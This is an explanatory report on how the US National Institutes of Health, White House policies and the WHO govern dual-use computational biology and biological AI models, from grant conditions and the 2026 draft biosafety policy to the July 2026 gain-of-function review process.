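# How the US National Institutes of Health and international public health bodies oversee dual-use computational biology

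## What dual-use computational biology is and who oversees it

Computational biology uses computers to study living things. Its practitioners compare genomes, predict the shapes of proteins, simulate epidemics and, increasingly, use AI models to design molecules that do not exist in nature. Most of this work aims at scientific and medical goals such as new drugs and vaccines. Some of it could also help someone cause harm, and biologists call such research "dual-use". In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funds biomedical research, oversees dual-use work mainly by attaching conditions to its grants. Internationally, the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, publishes nonbinding advice for governments and laboratories.

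### Dual-use research

WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines dual-use research as work done for peaceful and beneficial purposes that could also yield knowledge, methods, products or technologies for deliberate harm to people, animals, plants or the environment. This includes a lot of ordinary biology. For example, a laboratory might study how a flu virus evades the immune system to develop a better vaccine, but someone else could use the same knowledge to cause harm. Officials have therefore mostly used a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), which WHO describes as work that someone could easily misapply to do harm with little or no modification. US policies from 2012 to 2025 singled out DURC for special review. In July 2026 officials replaced them with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life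 Sciences Research* (2026), which centres on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, roughly meaning work that risks making a biological agent more harmful.

Biosafety means preventing accidents, such as a researcher catching an infection at work, while biosecurity means preventing theft, misuse and deliberate release. Computer files cannot infect people, so concerns about computational work are almost entirely about biosecurity. NIH's oldest rules, however, are biosafety rules for laboratories, which is one reason they fit computational work badly.

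The current oversight system grew out of a few alarms. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University described them at a workshop of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, and the Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025) includes her account. After the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, an Academies committee listed seven kinds of experiment that could lower the barriers to biological weapons, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In the early 2010s, researchers identified mutations that could let a dangerous bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Scientists and officials then argued over whether a journal article on the subject could serve as a blueprint for a weapon. Gronvall also stressed the drawbacks of restriction, blaming gaps in what scientists know about the H5N1 flu now circulating in birds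 and cows partly on how hard it has become to do the research.

### Models that predict, design and write

Those episodes concerned experiments with real viruses, whereas in silico research is done only on computers. The phrase is modeled on in vivo (in a living organism or cell) and in vitro (in a test tube). A biological AI model is an in silico tool that has learned patterns from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and uses them to predict or design biological molecules or whole genomes.

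*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews three well-known models that show the range of computational biology models. The first, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the likely shape from the order of the amino acids, while researchers otherwise have to work it out by slow laboratory methods.

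ESM3 designs proteins. Its developers used it to produce a new version of green fluorescent protein, a glowing molecule first found in jellyfish that biologists attach to other molecules to see them under a microscope. The new protein works, but its sequence matches the closest known fluorescent protein at only 58% of positions. That difference would correspond to hundreds of millions of years of natural evolution.

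Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all the major branches of life, and can generate new DNA sequences on the scale of a million letters.

People who discuss "AI that designs biology" often treat several very different abilities as one. Chan and colleagues distinguish predicting a shape, designing a working protein, writing a genome-length sequence, building an organism that lives, and building one that is dangerous. Success at one level does not imply success at the next. As of their review, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory.

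The boundary around biological models is also becoming less clear, because general-purpose chatbots can now operate specialist biological tools for users. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude designed proteins that bound their targets in laboratory tests. They also cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

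Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. The model consists of these weights and a fairly small amount of code. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

If a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through a website, it can watch for misuse, block users or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, it can't do any of this to downloaded copies. Anyone who has the file can run it on a private machine, train it further on other data and pass it on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, describes such releases as having "no undo button". A developer who later finds a problem can publish a corrected version and delete the original, but copies already downloaded will still work.

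Most biological AI tools are open-weight, and users can remove many safeguards from open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence on AI risks. Some tools are restricted, such as AlphaProteo, a protein-design system that Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use. But openness is the custom in computational science because it lets other scientists check a result and build on it. At the National Academies workshop, Feilim Mac Gabhann, of the journal *PLOS Computational Biology*, said that 98% of published studies in the field share their code. Researchers post models on general-purpose sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, often without going through a journal.

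### From computer to organism in five steps

Several people have to handle a biological design before it becomes more than text. In one harmless case, researchers recently used the Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, not people.

1. **Data.** Scientists collect DNA or protein sequences into databases. For the Evo models, these were genomes from across the living world.
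2. **Model.** Developers train a model on the data. They may then publish the weights.
3. **Design.** Someone asks the model for new sequences and filters the results. The researchers in this case took a small, well-studied phage called ΦX174 as their template.
4. **Synthetic DNA.** A commercial supplier, or a benchtop machine in the laboratory, turns the chosen sequence into physical DNA.
5. **Laboratory work.** Researchers put the DNA into cells and find out whether it does anything. Here the tests yielded 16 phages that worked.

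There is nothing to contain until the fourth step. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a National Academies study of AI in the life sciences, told the workshop that designs are hypotheses on a computer and become a concern as biological agents only when someone physically makes them. Many designs fail, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, likewise says that people must synthesize and test a design before they know whether it is useful or dangerous.

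Researchers disagree about how much protection the physical steps provide. In a randomized study of 153 people, access to general-purpose AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks drawn from virology, though those with access got somewhat further. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Chan and colleagues, who report both results, conclude that AI so far helps more with digital work than with physical work. They also cite a later analysis whose authors think such studies understate the risk, because the practical know-how that novices lack matters less than people assume. Models have improved a good deal since mid-2025, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the laboratory result.

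### Laws, funding conditions and guidance

Governments and international bodies can influence these five steps with three kinds of instrument, which differ in whom they bind and what happens to someone who disobeys.

Laws apply regardless of who funds the work. The clearest US example is the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin to register with the government and follow its security rules or face legal penalties. The program covers only the pathogens and toxins on its list. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no single overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity, and the program's penalties are the only enforceable legal ones in this area.

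A funding condition, which NIH formally calls a "term and condition of award," binds only those who accept the grant. An institution that breaks one can have its grant suspended or ended, and under the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy it can also lose eligibility for federal life sciences money for up to five years. That is a severe threat to a research university but may not be one to a company funded by private investment. A footnote in the policy states that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research by every US entity would need further legislation.

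Grant conditions are sometimes backed by law. Federal grantees must now confirm that their compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government, so an institution that lies about its compliance risks liability under the act as well as the loss of its grant.

Guidance is not binding, but others may adopt its recommendations voluntarily, write them into contracts or turn them into one of the two stronger instruments.

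US oversight of synthetic DNA sales began with guidance and now includes a condition on federal funding. The health department's guidance, summarized in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, recommends that makers of synthetic DNA check what customers order and who the customers are. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences money to buy only from suppliers that carry out such checks. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Privately funded laboratories can still buy from any supplier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, wants Congress to legislate. In NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan call for a statute covering every supplier, whoever the buyer is, and point out that a later administration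 can revise an executive policy.

The titles of these documents do not reliably show who must follow them. Despite their name, the NIH Guidelines are mandatory for grantees as a condition of funding. The WHO document with "framework" in its title is advice. A White House "policy" binds federal agencies, and applies to a scientist only when an agency writes it into a grant.

### The bodies that can act

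NIH describes itself as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Its Office of Science Policy manages the NIH Guidelines, the rules for laboratory work with engineered genetic material that NIH first issued nearly 50 years ago. The office also receives reports of laboratory accidents and answers institutions' questions about the July 2026 policy.

The **Department of Health and Human Services (HHS)**, the cabinet department that contains NIH, runs the Federal Select Agent Program with the Department of Agriculture. Its emergency-preparedness arm, ASPR, published the DNA screening guidance.

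The **White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)** advises the president and coordinates science policy across agencies. Unlike NIH, it does not award research grants, but it approved the July 2026 policy, which every federal funder of life sciences must carry out. Under that policy, it will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

Institutional biosafety committees at universities, hospitals and companies review their own institutions' laboratory work with engineered genetic material. Under current rules, an institution with NIH support must register its committee with the agency and report serious accidents within 30 days, or immediately in some cases (NIH, 2026). Since June 2025, institutions have also had to post the minutes of committee meetings online. In August 2026, NIH proposed extending the rules to biohazards generally, including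 unmodified germs that cause human disease. The proposal still concerns laboratories, so these committees have little to review in a project done entirely on computers.

The fourth step also involves the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, which is to write the technical standards for DNA screening and test the screening software.

| Step | Who can act in the United States | On what authority |
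|---|---|---|
| Data | NIH, for data it funds or stores | Conditions on grants and on access to its databases |
| Model | NIH and other funders while the grant runs; the developer at release | Funding conditions, then largely the developer's own choice |
| Design | The researcher's institution and the funder, once a proposal includes making the designed agent | Funding conditions |
| Synthetic DNA | Suppliers, working to NIST's standards | A funding condition on the buyer; voluntary for other sales |
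| Laboratory work | Biosafety committees and NIH; the Federal Select Agent Program for listed agents | Funding conditions; law for listed agents |

WHO does not appear in the table because it cannot impose requirements on dual-use research at any of the five steps. It does not license or punish laboratories. It publishes its framework as a starting point for countries to adapt, and a group of 20 outside experts advises it on dual-use research. *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (WHO, 2026) suggests that governments draw on the framework when they write their own laws and regulations, which is the main way WHO's advice could become binding. Countries that do so will have to decide for themselves how to weigh the risks of a piece of dual-use research against its benefits, since, as WHO acknowledges, there is still no international standard for this.

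## What NIH can require of the institutions it funds

NIH has a very large research budget and can set the terms of its funding, but Congress has not made it a general regulator of biology. Nearly everything it can require of a scientist, including one who works only on a computer, comes from those funding terms.

### How a rule becomes a condition of a grant

Federal policies on risky research usually begin as instructions to government agencies. They lack the force of law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains, but they become mandatory in practice once an agency writes them into the terms of its grants and contracts.

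NIH usually starts by telling applicants, in a numbered notice, what will change and when. A university then submits an application, which an official signs on behalf of the whole institution. The university rather than the individual scientist is normally the legal recipient of the grant. If NIH decides to fund the project, it sends a Notice of Award, whose standard wording makes the money subject to terms "incorporated either directly or by reference". A rule can therefore bind the university even if the Notice of Award only cites it. NIH told new grantees in a letter that accepting an award obliges them to know these terms and comply with them.

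According to NIH's *Notice of National Biosafety Stewardship Month and Health and Safety Requirements*, an institution that receives NIH money for work with engineered genetic material must apply the NIH Guidelines to all such work, regardless of who funds it. For example, if a university has one NIH grant for this kind of work, a similar experiment there funded by a private foundation must also follow the NIH Guidelines.

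If a university breaks the terms of its funding, the funding agency can take the money back or refuse to fund it in future. The heavier penalties in the July 2026 policy also work through funding, and the law firm Butler Snow warns institutions that much of the risk lies in the certifications they sign. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the health department's inspector general can impose civil fines on any violator, including those who have never applied for a grant.

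NIH cannot watch every laboratory it funds, so it depends on universities to police their own staff, with uneven results. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) cites research finding that high-status lead scientists often resist safety requirements, and that compliance therefore varies between research settings.

### Who stays outside

These terms don't apply to organizations that take no federal money. A company that trains a protein-design model with its investors' money has no obligations to NIH unless it wants data from NIH's restricted databases, which have their own conditions. The same is true of a research institute that a foundation runs entirely on its own funds. If the foundation instead supports a project at a university that takes federal money, the terms can apply to that project.

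Nobody has good figures on how much risky work this leaves out. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. The Congressional Research Service, which reports the estimate, says it is unclear how much of that research would count as high-risk under federal definitions. The estimate also covers work with real pathogens, so it is a poor guide to who builds biological AI models.

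The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity have both recommended extending oversight to some privately funded research. Supporters say this would bring the whole country up to one standard and show the government what private laboratories are doing. Opponents of new requirements generally worry about cost and about research moving to countries with looser rules. Even some of the bolder proposals in Congress would apply only to federally funded research. The Risky Research Review Act, which a Senate committee discussed in July 2024, would have created an independent board with binding authority over whether federal agencies could fund high-risk proposals.

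### The biosafety rules and the 2026 draft

The NIH Guidelines are the oldest example of NIH's power. NIH traces them to a meeting of scientists worried about the health and environmental risks of recombinant DNA, which researchers make by combining DNA from different sources. NIH issued the first version in 1976 and has amended it many times since.

The Guidelines use two scales, both numbered one to four, that are easy to confuse. Risk groups describe the organism. Agents in Risk Group 1 do not cause disease in healthy adults, while those in Risk Group 4 are likely to cause serious or fatal disease for which there is usually no treatment. Biosafety levels describe the precautions in the laboratory, from an open bench up to the isolation facilities used for the most dangerous viruses. An institutional biosafety committee decides which precautions a proposed experiment needs, based on the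 organism and what the scientist plans to do with it. Many universities also have these committees review other hazardous work, although NIH does not require it. Since June 2025, NIH (2025) has published the names and roles of all committee members.

These requirements begin when someone creates or handles a physical molecule. A student who designs a new gene on a laptop doesn't have to submit anything to the committee, but the Guidelines apply if the student orders the DNA and puts it into cells.

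NIH now wants to replace the Guidelines. On August 19, 2026 it released the Draft NIH Biosafety Policy for Research Involving Biohazards, which appears in full in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). The draft covers biomedical research "in laboratory settings" that carries a known or potential risk to human health and involves any of the following:

- naturally occurring bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites that cause disease in humans
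- cells, viruses or organisms, other than plants, that scientists have genetically modified
- toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that spread and damage the brain) and other proteins that clump together in a similar way
- cells or organisms, other than plants, that contain any of the above

This list covers much more than engineered DNA. A laboratory that grows unmodified tuberculosis bacteria, for example, would come under NIH's biosafety rules for the first time, though it may already follow similar precautions for other reasons. But the draft also drops genetically modified plants, some of which committees currently have to approve, and lets one or a few committee members approve certain low-risk experiments on behalf of the rest.

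The draft would also give NIH more control over institutions. An institution currently comes under the policy if it receives NIH money for research with engineered genetic material. Under the draft, any NIH funding would bring all covered research at the institution under the policy, whoever paid for it. Each institution would have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for up to four years and could later restrict or withdraw. Since no covered research could begin without an approved assurance, withdrawing one would presumably stop such work across the institution. Institutions would also have to post online their incident reports, which the public can currently get through freedom of information requests.

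None of this would apply to computational work. The draft defines laboratory research as research conducted in facilities at biosafety levels 1 to 4, including animal rooms, shared laboratory facilities and clinical settings. Offices and data centers are not included. Oddly, a university whose only NIH grant paid for protein-design software would have to apply the policy to its pathogen laboratories but not to the software project.

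AI appears once in the draft, as an example in the definition of a "novel agent or organism". The term covers agents and organisms that do not exist in nature and that someone has deliberately designed, including organisms made using synthetic biology together with AI. If a novel agent has no risk group or recommended containment level in the standard US laboratory safety manual, both NIH and the local committee would have to approve the work before it started. For AI-designed organisms, this check would come only at the laboratory stage, after the model has been trained and the design is finished.

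Researchers used the Evo models to design bacteriophages that did not exist in nature, so on a plain reading the phages would count as novel agents. But they infect bacteria, and the policy covers only work with a known or potential risk to human health. A committee would have to decide whether the phages pose such a risk before it knew whether the policy applied to them.

The draft's method for assessing risk may also be a poor fit for AI designs. When an organism contains sequences from several sources, scientists would have to consider the risk group of each source, then what each sequence does, then whether the combination might be more dangerous than its parts. They would start by assuming that each sequence behaves as it did in its original host. This is sensible for stitched-together pieces of known viruses, but less helpful for a sequence written by a model, which has no original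 host. That leaves only the questions about function and combination, which are the hardest to answer from the sequence alone.

In comments to NIH in March 2026, before the draft came out, ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety specialists, had asked for a more ambitious policy. It urged the agency to consolidate US biosafety and biosecurity rules into one risk-based approach, to check where a new policy would duplicate or conflict with existing requirements, and to consider human, animal and environmental health together. The draft allows research that another federal agency regulates to go ahead under that agency's oversight, which may reduce some duplication, but it remains a policy about human health in laboratories.

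NIH took comments until October 19, 2026, and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The requirements would take effect six months after publication, so they could not begin before April 2027 even if NIH had published them right after comments closed. The existing Guidelines apply until the new requirements take effect.

### Dual-use rules built around lists

A biosafety committee mainly checks whether dangerous material will stay inside the laboratory. The dual-use policies were meant to find research whose results someone could misuse, so a rule about AI models would fit more naturally in them.

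The White House issued the first of these policies in 2012, for federal agencies, and a companion policy for research institutions in 2014. The 2014 policy covered certain kinds of experiments with 15 listed agents and toxins, such as experiments that might make a pathogen more harmful. Like the biosafety rules, it tied compliance to funding. Institutions had a year to prepare, and after September 2015 they had to certify compliance when they applied for funding, according to the Federal Register notice (2014).

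Because review started with a listed agent, a project done entirely on a computer had no obvious way into the process. Someone could have trained a model on the genomes of all 15 agents without handling any of them. In a 2020 article in *Science*, Sam Weiss Evans and colleagues also objected that a list "assumes that we already know what to worry about". The July 2026 policy moves away from a limited list of pathogens and towards the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

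A separate set of rules grew out of the bird flu experiments of 2011 and 2012, which NIH had funded. "Gain of function" is a broad term for any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and much research of this kind is routine. Policymakers were worried about the small part of it that might produce a virus capable of causing a pandemic. In October 2014, after several unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH's infectious disease institute then sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying the projects and contracts it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

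In January 2017 the White House published guidance on how agencies could resume funding such work if they set up a special review. The guidance covered research that officials expected would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. All three involve physical viruses, so the guidance again did not cover purely computational work. The Department of Health and Human Services published its own review framework that December. No other department did, and none has reported funding research of this kind.

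The main weakness of the 2017 system was that it depended heavily on whether funding agency officials thought a project met the definition. The best-known dispute concerns an NIH-funded study of bat coronaviruses by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Scientists there added proteins from other coronaviruses to a bat virus and found that the modified virus could infect human cells. Critics say the 2014 pause should have covered the study and that the department should later have reviewed it under the 2017 framework. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that the project met neither policy's definition.

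Computation entered this debate mostly as part of the solution. Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that it helps scientists anticipate how viruses will evolve and prepare vaccines. Opponents argue that an accident could start a pandemic and that safer methods, such as computer modeling and AI design tools, could provide the same benefits. This may help explain why officials were slow to treat computational biology as a hazard, since simulating an enhanced virus looked more responsible than growing one.

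### The 2024 policy and its advice on computation

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy merged the two sets of rules into a single policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

The policy divided risky research into two categories. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern. Its list of agents grew from 15 to include everything on the federal select agent list (68 entries in August 2024), the pathogens in Risk Group 4, and some of those in Risk Group 3. To qualify, a project also had to be reasonably likely to produce one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and the institution or the funder had to judge that it met the general definition of research of concern.

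Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, or PEPPs. Experiments have made these pathogens more dangerous, and they could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease. Proposals in this category also needed department-level review by officials who did not report to the head of the office that might fund the work.

NIH planned to carry out the policy through its grants. According to COGR, an association of research universities, the part of NIH funding the project would decide after the reviews whether to go ahead, and would write the necessary conditions into the award notice. The university would then report annually on Category 1 projects and every six months on Category 2 projects, and give a yearly assurance that it was following the policy.

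None of these requirements applied to computational research. The U.S. Government placed it in Section 6 of the policy, "Research Outside of Policy Scope", where section 6.2.2 offered voluntary guidance on in silico models. The guidance encouraged institutions to oversee computational research, whoever funded it, if the work could lead to models "directly enabling the design of a PEPP or a novel biological agent or toxin". Institutions did not have to certify or report anything, and they faced no penalty for not following the guidance.

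Still, the guidance did identify the model itself as a possible source of risk, even if nobody had made anything with it. Some universities passed the advice on. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County told its researchers that organizations were encouraged to assess any research that might pose biosafety or biosecurity risks, including in silico studies and the use of AI to model or manipulate biological systems. This wording could cover almost any work with a biological AI model, which is much broader than the federal text's focus on models that directly enable the design of something dangerous. The policy never took effect, so it is impossible to know how many institutions would have acted on the advice, or which version they would have followed.

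The people who would have had to apply the policy found even its mandatory parts hard to use. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff, scientists and others for a two-day workshop at the University of Nevada, Reno. They sorted more than 200,000 words of recorded discussion into themes. Participants generally supported the policy's goals but found it long and repetitive, and complained that it left important terms undefined. Some said they "literally don't know how to apply this" or how to explain it to scientists. They expected universities to disagree about which projects the same sentence covered.

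Participants were also unhappy that the policy created new administrative work without funding it, and that it applied only to federally funded research. They worried that projects might move to places with less supervision. For the projects it covered, they wanted practical examples, standard training materials and a clearer account of what inspections would involve.

The workshop organizers invited people through professional networks, and biosafety staff who agree to spend two days discussing a new policy may have stronger opinions about it than their colleagues. The workshop also took place seven months before the policy was due to start. NIH (2025) did not publish its instructions for carrying out the policy until January 10, so some of the missing guidance may simply have been late. The complaint about vague definitions is harder to explain by timing, because the definitions were in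 the policy itself.

It also suggests that making the computational guidance mandatory would have been difficult. Biosafety officers who could not tell which virus experiments the policy covered would have had to decide which computer models "directly" enable the design of a pathogen, and few of them have any training in computational biology.

### The 2025 order and the suspended projects

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It called for officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy and the federal framework for screening synthetic DNA orders, and to develop a strategy for managing the risks of research that is not federally funded. It also led NIH and other agencies to stop funding certain work immediately.

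NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), numbered NOT-OD-25-112, came out two days later and replaced the January instructions. In a memo to scientists in its own laboratories, NIH said the order's definitions now took precedence over its version of the 2024 policy. NIH also told them to look for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in their work and to identify safe ways to halt it.

On June 18, NIH gave grantees more detail in a second notice, NOT-OD-25-127. The notice, which the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) page quotes at length, defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by making the agent more harmful or better at spreading. NIH said it would end its support for such projects if foreign organizations were conducting them in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight. It would suspend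 all the others, including collaborations without NIH funding, at least until a new policy was in place.

Every institution with an NIH award had until June 30 to review its ongoing research and report any matching project that NIH had not already identified. That left 12 days for a job that universities had previously been given a year to prepare for. The Department of Agriculture sent its own grantees a similar notice on June 20.

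The definition in Executive Order 14292 covers activities that "could result in significant societal consequences" and that seek or achieve at least one of seven listed outcomes. It does not mention computers, and its literal wording leaves open whether simulating a more transmissible virus counts as research "on an infectious agent". Universities had to work with this definition until the replacement policy came out on July 28, 2026, almost 15 months after the order.

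NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis is a serious disease, but it spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so scientists do not usually see the bacterium as a likely cause of a dangerous outbreak. Under the 2024 policy, a tuberculosis experiment would have counted as Category 2 only if it involved or was likely to produce a pathogen capable of wide and uncontrollable spread. The 2025 definition is broader and depends on whether the work could have significant consequences for society.

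Other suspensions puzzled scientists more. Some of the projects studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly. NIH has since paused at least a few more studies. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, the projects it identified under the two 2025 notices will remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements for applying the July 2026 policy.

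## How a grant proposal is reviewed under the July 2026 US policy

The projects that NIH paused in 2025 are waiting for a new review system, which officials set out in a 12-page policy dated July 20, 2026 and released on July 28. The policy bars federal funding for some research and sends borderline proposals to a new national panel. It also requires scientists and universities to sign statements about which kind of proposal they are submitting.

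### What the policy prohibits

The U.S. Government policy defines dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research by two tests. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes, in brief, are:

1. making the agent more harmful
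2. weakening the body's immune response or a vaccine's protection against it
3. making it resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The seventh outcome covers rebuilding the 1918 flu virus, which government scientists have already done. A footnote places mirror organisms under the first outcome. These would be microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, and in theory they could threaten all life on Earth. No government had passed a law against such research, according to Huxiu, and some scientists think a ban is premature.

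The policy defines "biological agent" very broadly, as any microbe, infectious material or toxin, or any component of one, that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing, or spoil food or equipment. Almost any germ qualifies, so the main limit on the definition is the test of societal consequences. The policy's examples of such consequences include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals and a loss of agricultural trade. An "information hazard" can also count, although the policy doesn't define the term, which usually means information that could itself help someone cause harm.

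According to another footnote, some of this research will help produce medical countermeasures, and readers should weigh that benefit against the possible harm. It is unclear whether a large enough benefit could take a project out of the prohibited category, or whether benefits matter only in borderline cases.

The policy also restricts research abroad, so there are four categories in all:

| Research | Federal funding |
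|---|---|
| DGOF research | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF research, which could lead to one of the seven outcomes and have serious consequences for society | Allowed after the independent third-party review body (ITPRB) has reviewed it and made a recommendation |
| Any life sciences research in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other research that could reasonably pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the funding agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to manage it |

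The top two rows differ in how likely the bad outcome is. Research has "the potential" for an outcome only if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not similarly explain "substantial risk", the threshold at which a project cannot be funded. Two careful reviewers could therefore agree on how likely the outcome is and still disagree about whether the government may fund the work.

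### What the scientist and the university sign

Suppose a university laboratory wants NIH money to find out whether a respiratory virus could become resistant to a new antibody drug. Doctors would want to know this before relying on the drug, but resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes.

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must decide before applying whether the project meets the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research, and confirm that judgment in a signed statement called the attestation. The scientist must consider biological, physical, technological, informational and "epistemic" risks. The policy also leaves "epistemic" undefined. The application must name the key personnel and their institutions, including any foreign collaborators.

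If the antibody project might qualify, the university's institutional review entity must help write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits before the scientist submits the proposal. The entity has at least five members, who need enough expertise to judge potential DGOF research and must have no conflict of interest in the project. The policy encourages universities to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee, but the review entity is separate from that committee and considers what the experiment might create or reveal.

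Another official, the institutional contact for dangerous gain-of-function research, certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. The university must also attest that it has evaluated the proposal and that the scientist's attestation is correct. The university therefore shares responsibility for a scientist's mistake.

The policy contradicts itself about which institutions need a review entity and a contact. The section on responsibilities requires them only at institutions whose federally funded research has the potential for DGOF, but the section on implementation requires them at every institution that receives federal life sciences funding. Under the second wording, a small college whose only grant pays for plant genetics would have to recruit a five-person committee that might never have anything to review.

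Universities with federal life sciences funding must also check research that the government doesn't pay for. Once a year, they must report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF work to their main federal funder, which is to treat the information as confidential business information where appropriate. The policy doesn't forbid this work, but it "strongly" encourages universities to develop plans to prevent and stop it. It also encourages institutions without federal money to set up equivalent oversight. Under the policy, not doing so could count against them if they seek federal funding later.

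### What NIH and the new panel do

If NIH is considering funding the antibody proposal, its staff review the attestation and look for problems that the scientist and university missed. They do this for every life sciences proposal that NIH is considering funding, even when the scientist attested that there was nothing to review. NIH must also send attestations to the White House budget office and the ITPRB.

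If the proposal involves potential DGOF research, NIH notifies the university and the panel and requests a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. Waiting until this point to request these longer documents saves work, because most grant applications are not funded.

The plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure no DGOF research takes place. For the antibody project, for example, the laboratory might replace the live virus with a harmless stand-in that carries only one of its proteins. The plan can also include stricter cybersecurity, limits on who may enter the laboratory, controls on sharing technology, and notice to journals before the scientists submit a manuscript. The policy places no obligations on journals, but it suggests that editors consider extra review for such papers.

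The policy adds that this is "not a plan on how to allow" DGOF or potential DGOF research. Taken literally, the statement conflicts with the funding table, which allows potential DGOF research after review. Officials probably want scientists to redesign a borderline project until it is no longer dangerous, and the panel to check that they have done so. If so, a scientist who argues that a risky experiment is worth doing has misunderstood the purpose of the review.

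The ITPRB will consist of government officials and outside experts. The policy lists fields such as microbiology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity, ethics, law enforcement and biodefense. It does not list computational biology or AI, but the panel may add other relevant fields. The panel must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and intelligence and defense agencies must have a chance to share what they know.

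The panel should finish within 90 calendar days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable". A project can get a faster review, lasting at most 30 days, if its potential benefits exceed its risks and it either responds to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. The head of the funding agency must consult the director of OSTP and the national security adviser before requesting one.

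After its review, the panel makes a recommendation, and NIH decides whether to fund the project. The policy doesn't specify what happens if NIH wants to fund a project that the panel advised against. Each year the panel must publish a report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information.

### After the award

If NIH funds the antibody project, the scientist and the review entity must accept the mitigation plan as a term of the award. The review entity then checks at least once a year that the laboratory is following the plan and that the plan still suits the work. NIH has to approve any changes.

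If a funded project that did not go to the panel later starts to look like potential DGOF research, the scientist should halt it, prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis with the review entity and tell NIH. If any project, even one the panel approved, may have become DGOF research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the university's contact, the review entity and NIH within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule partly answers the common objection that scientists can't always predict the result of an experiment. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, makes this point in Huxiu's translation of the *Science* report, adding that this is why scientists do experiments. A scientist who promptly reports an unanticipated result has followed the rules. But scientists can also face penalties under the policy for failing "to recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF research, even though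 that failure can be an honest mistake.

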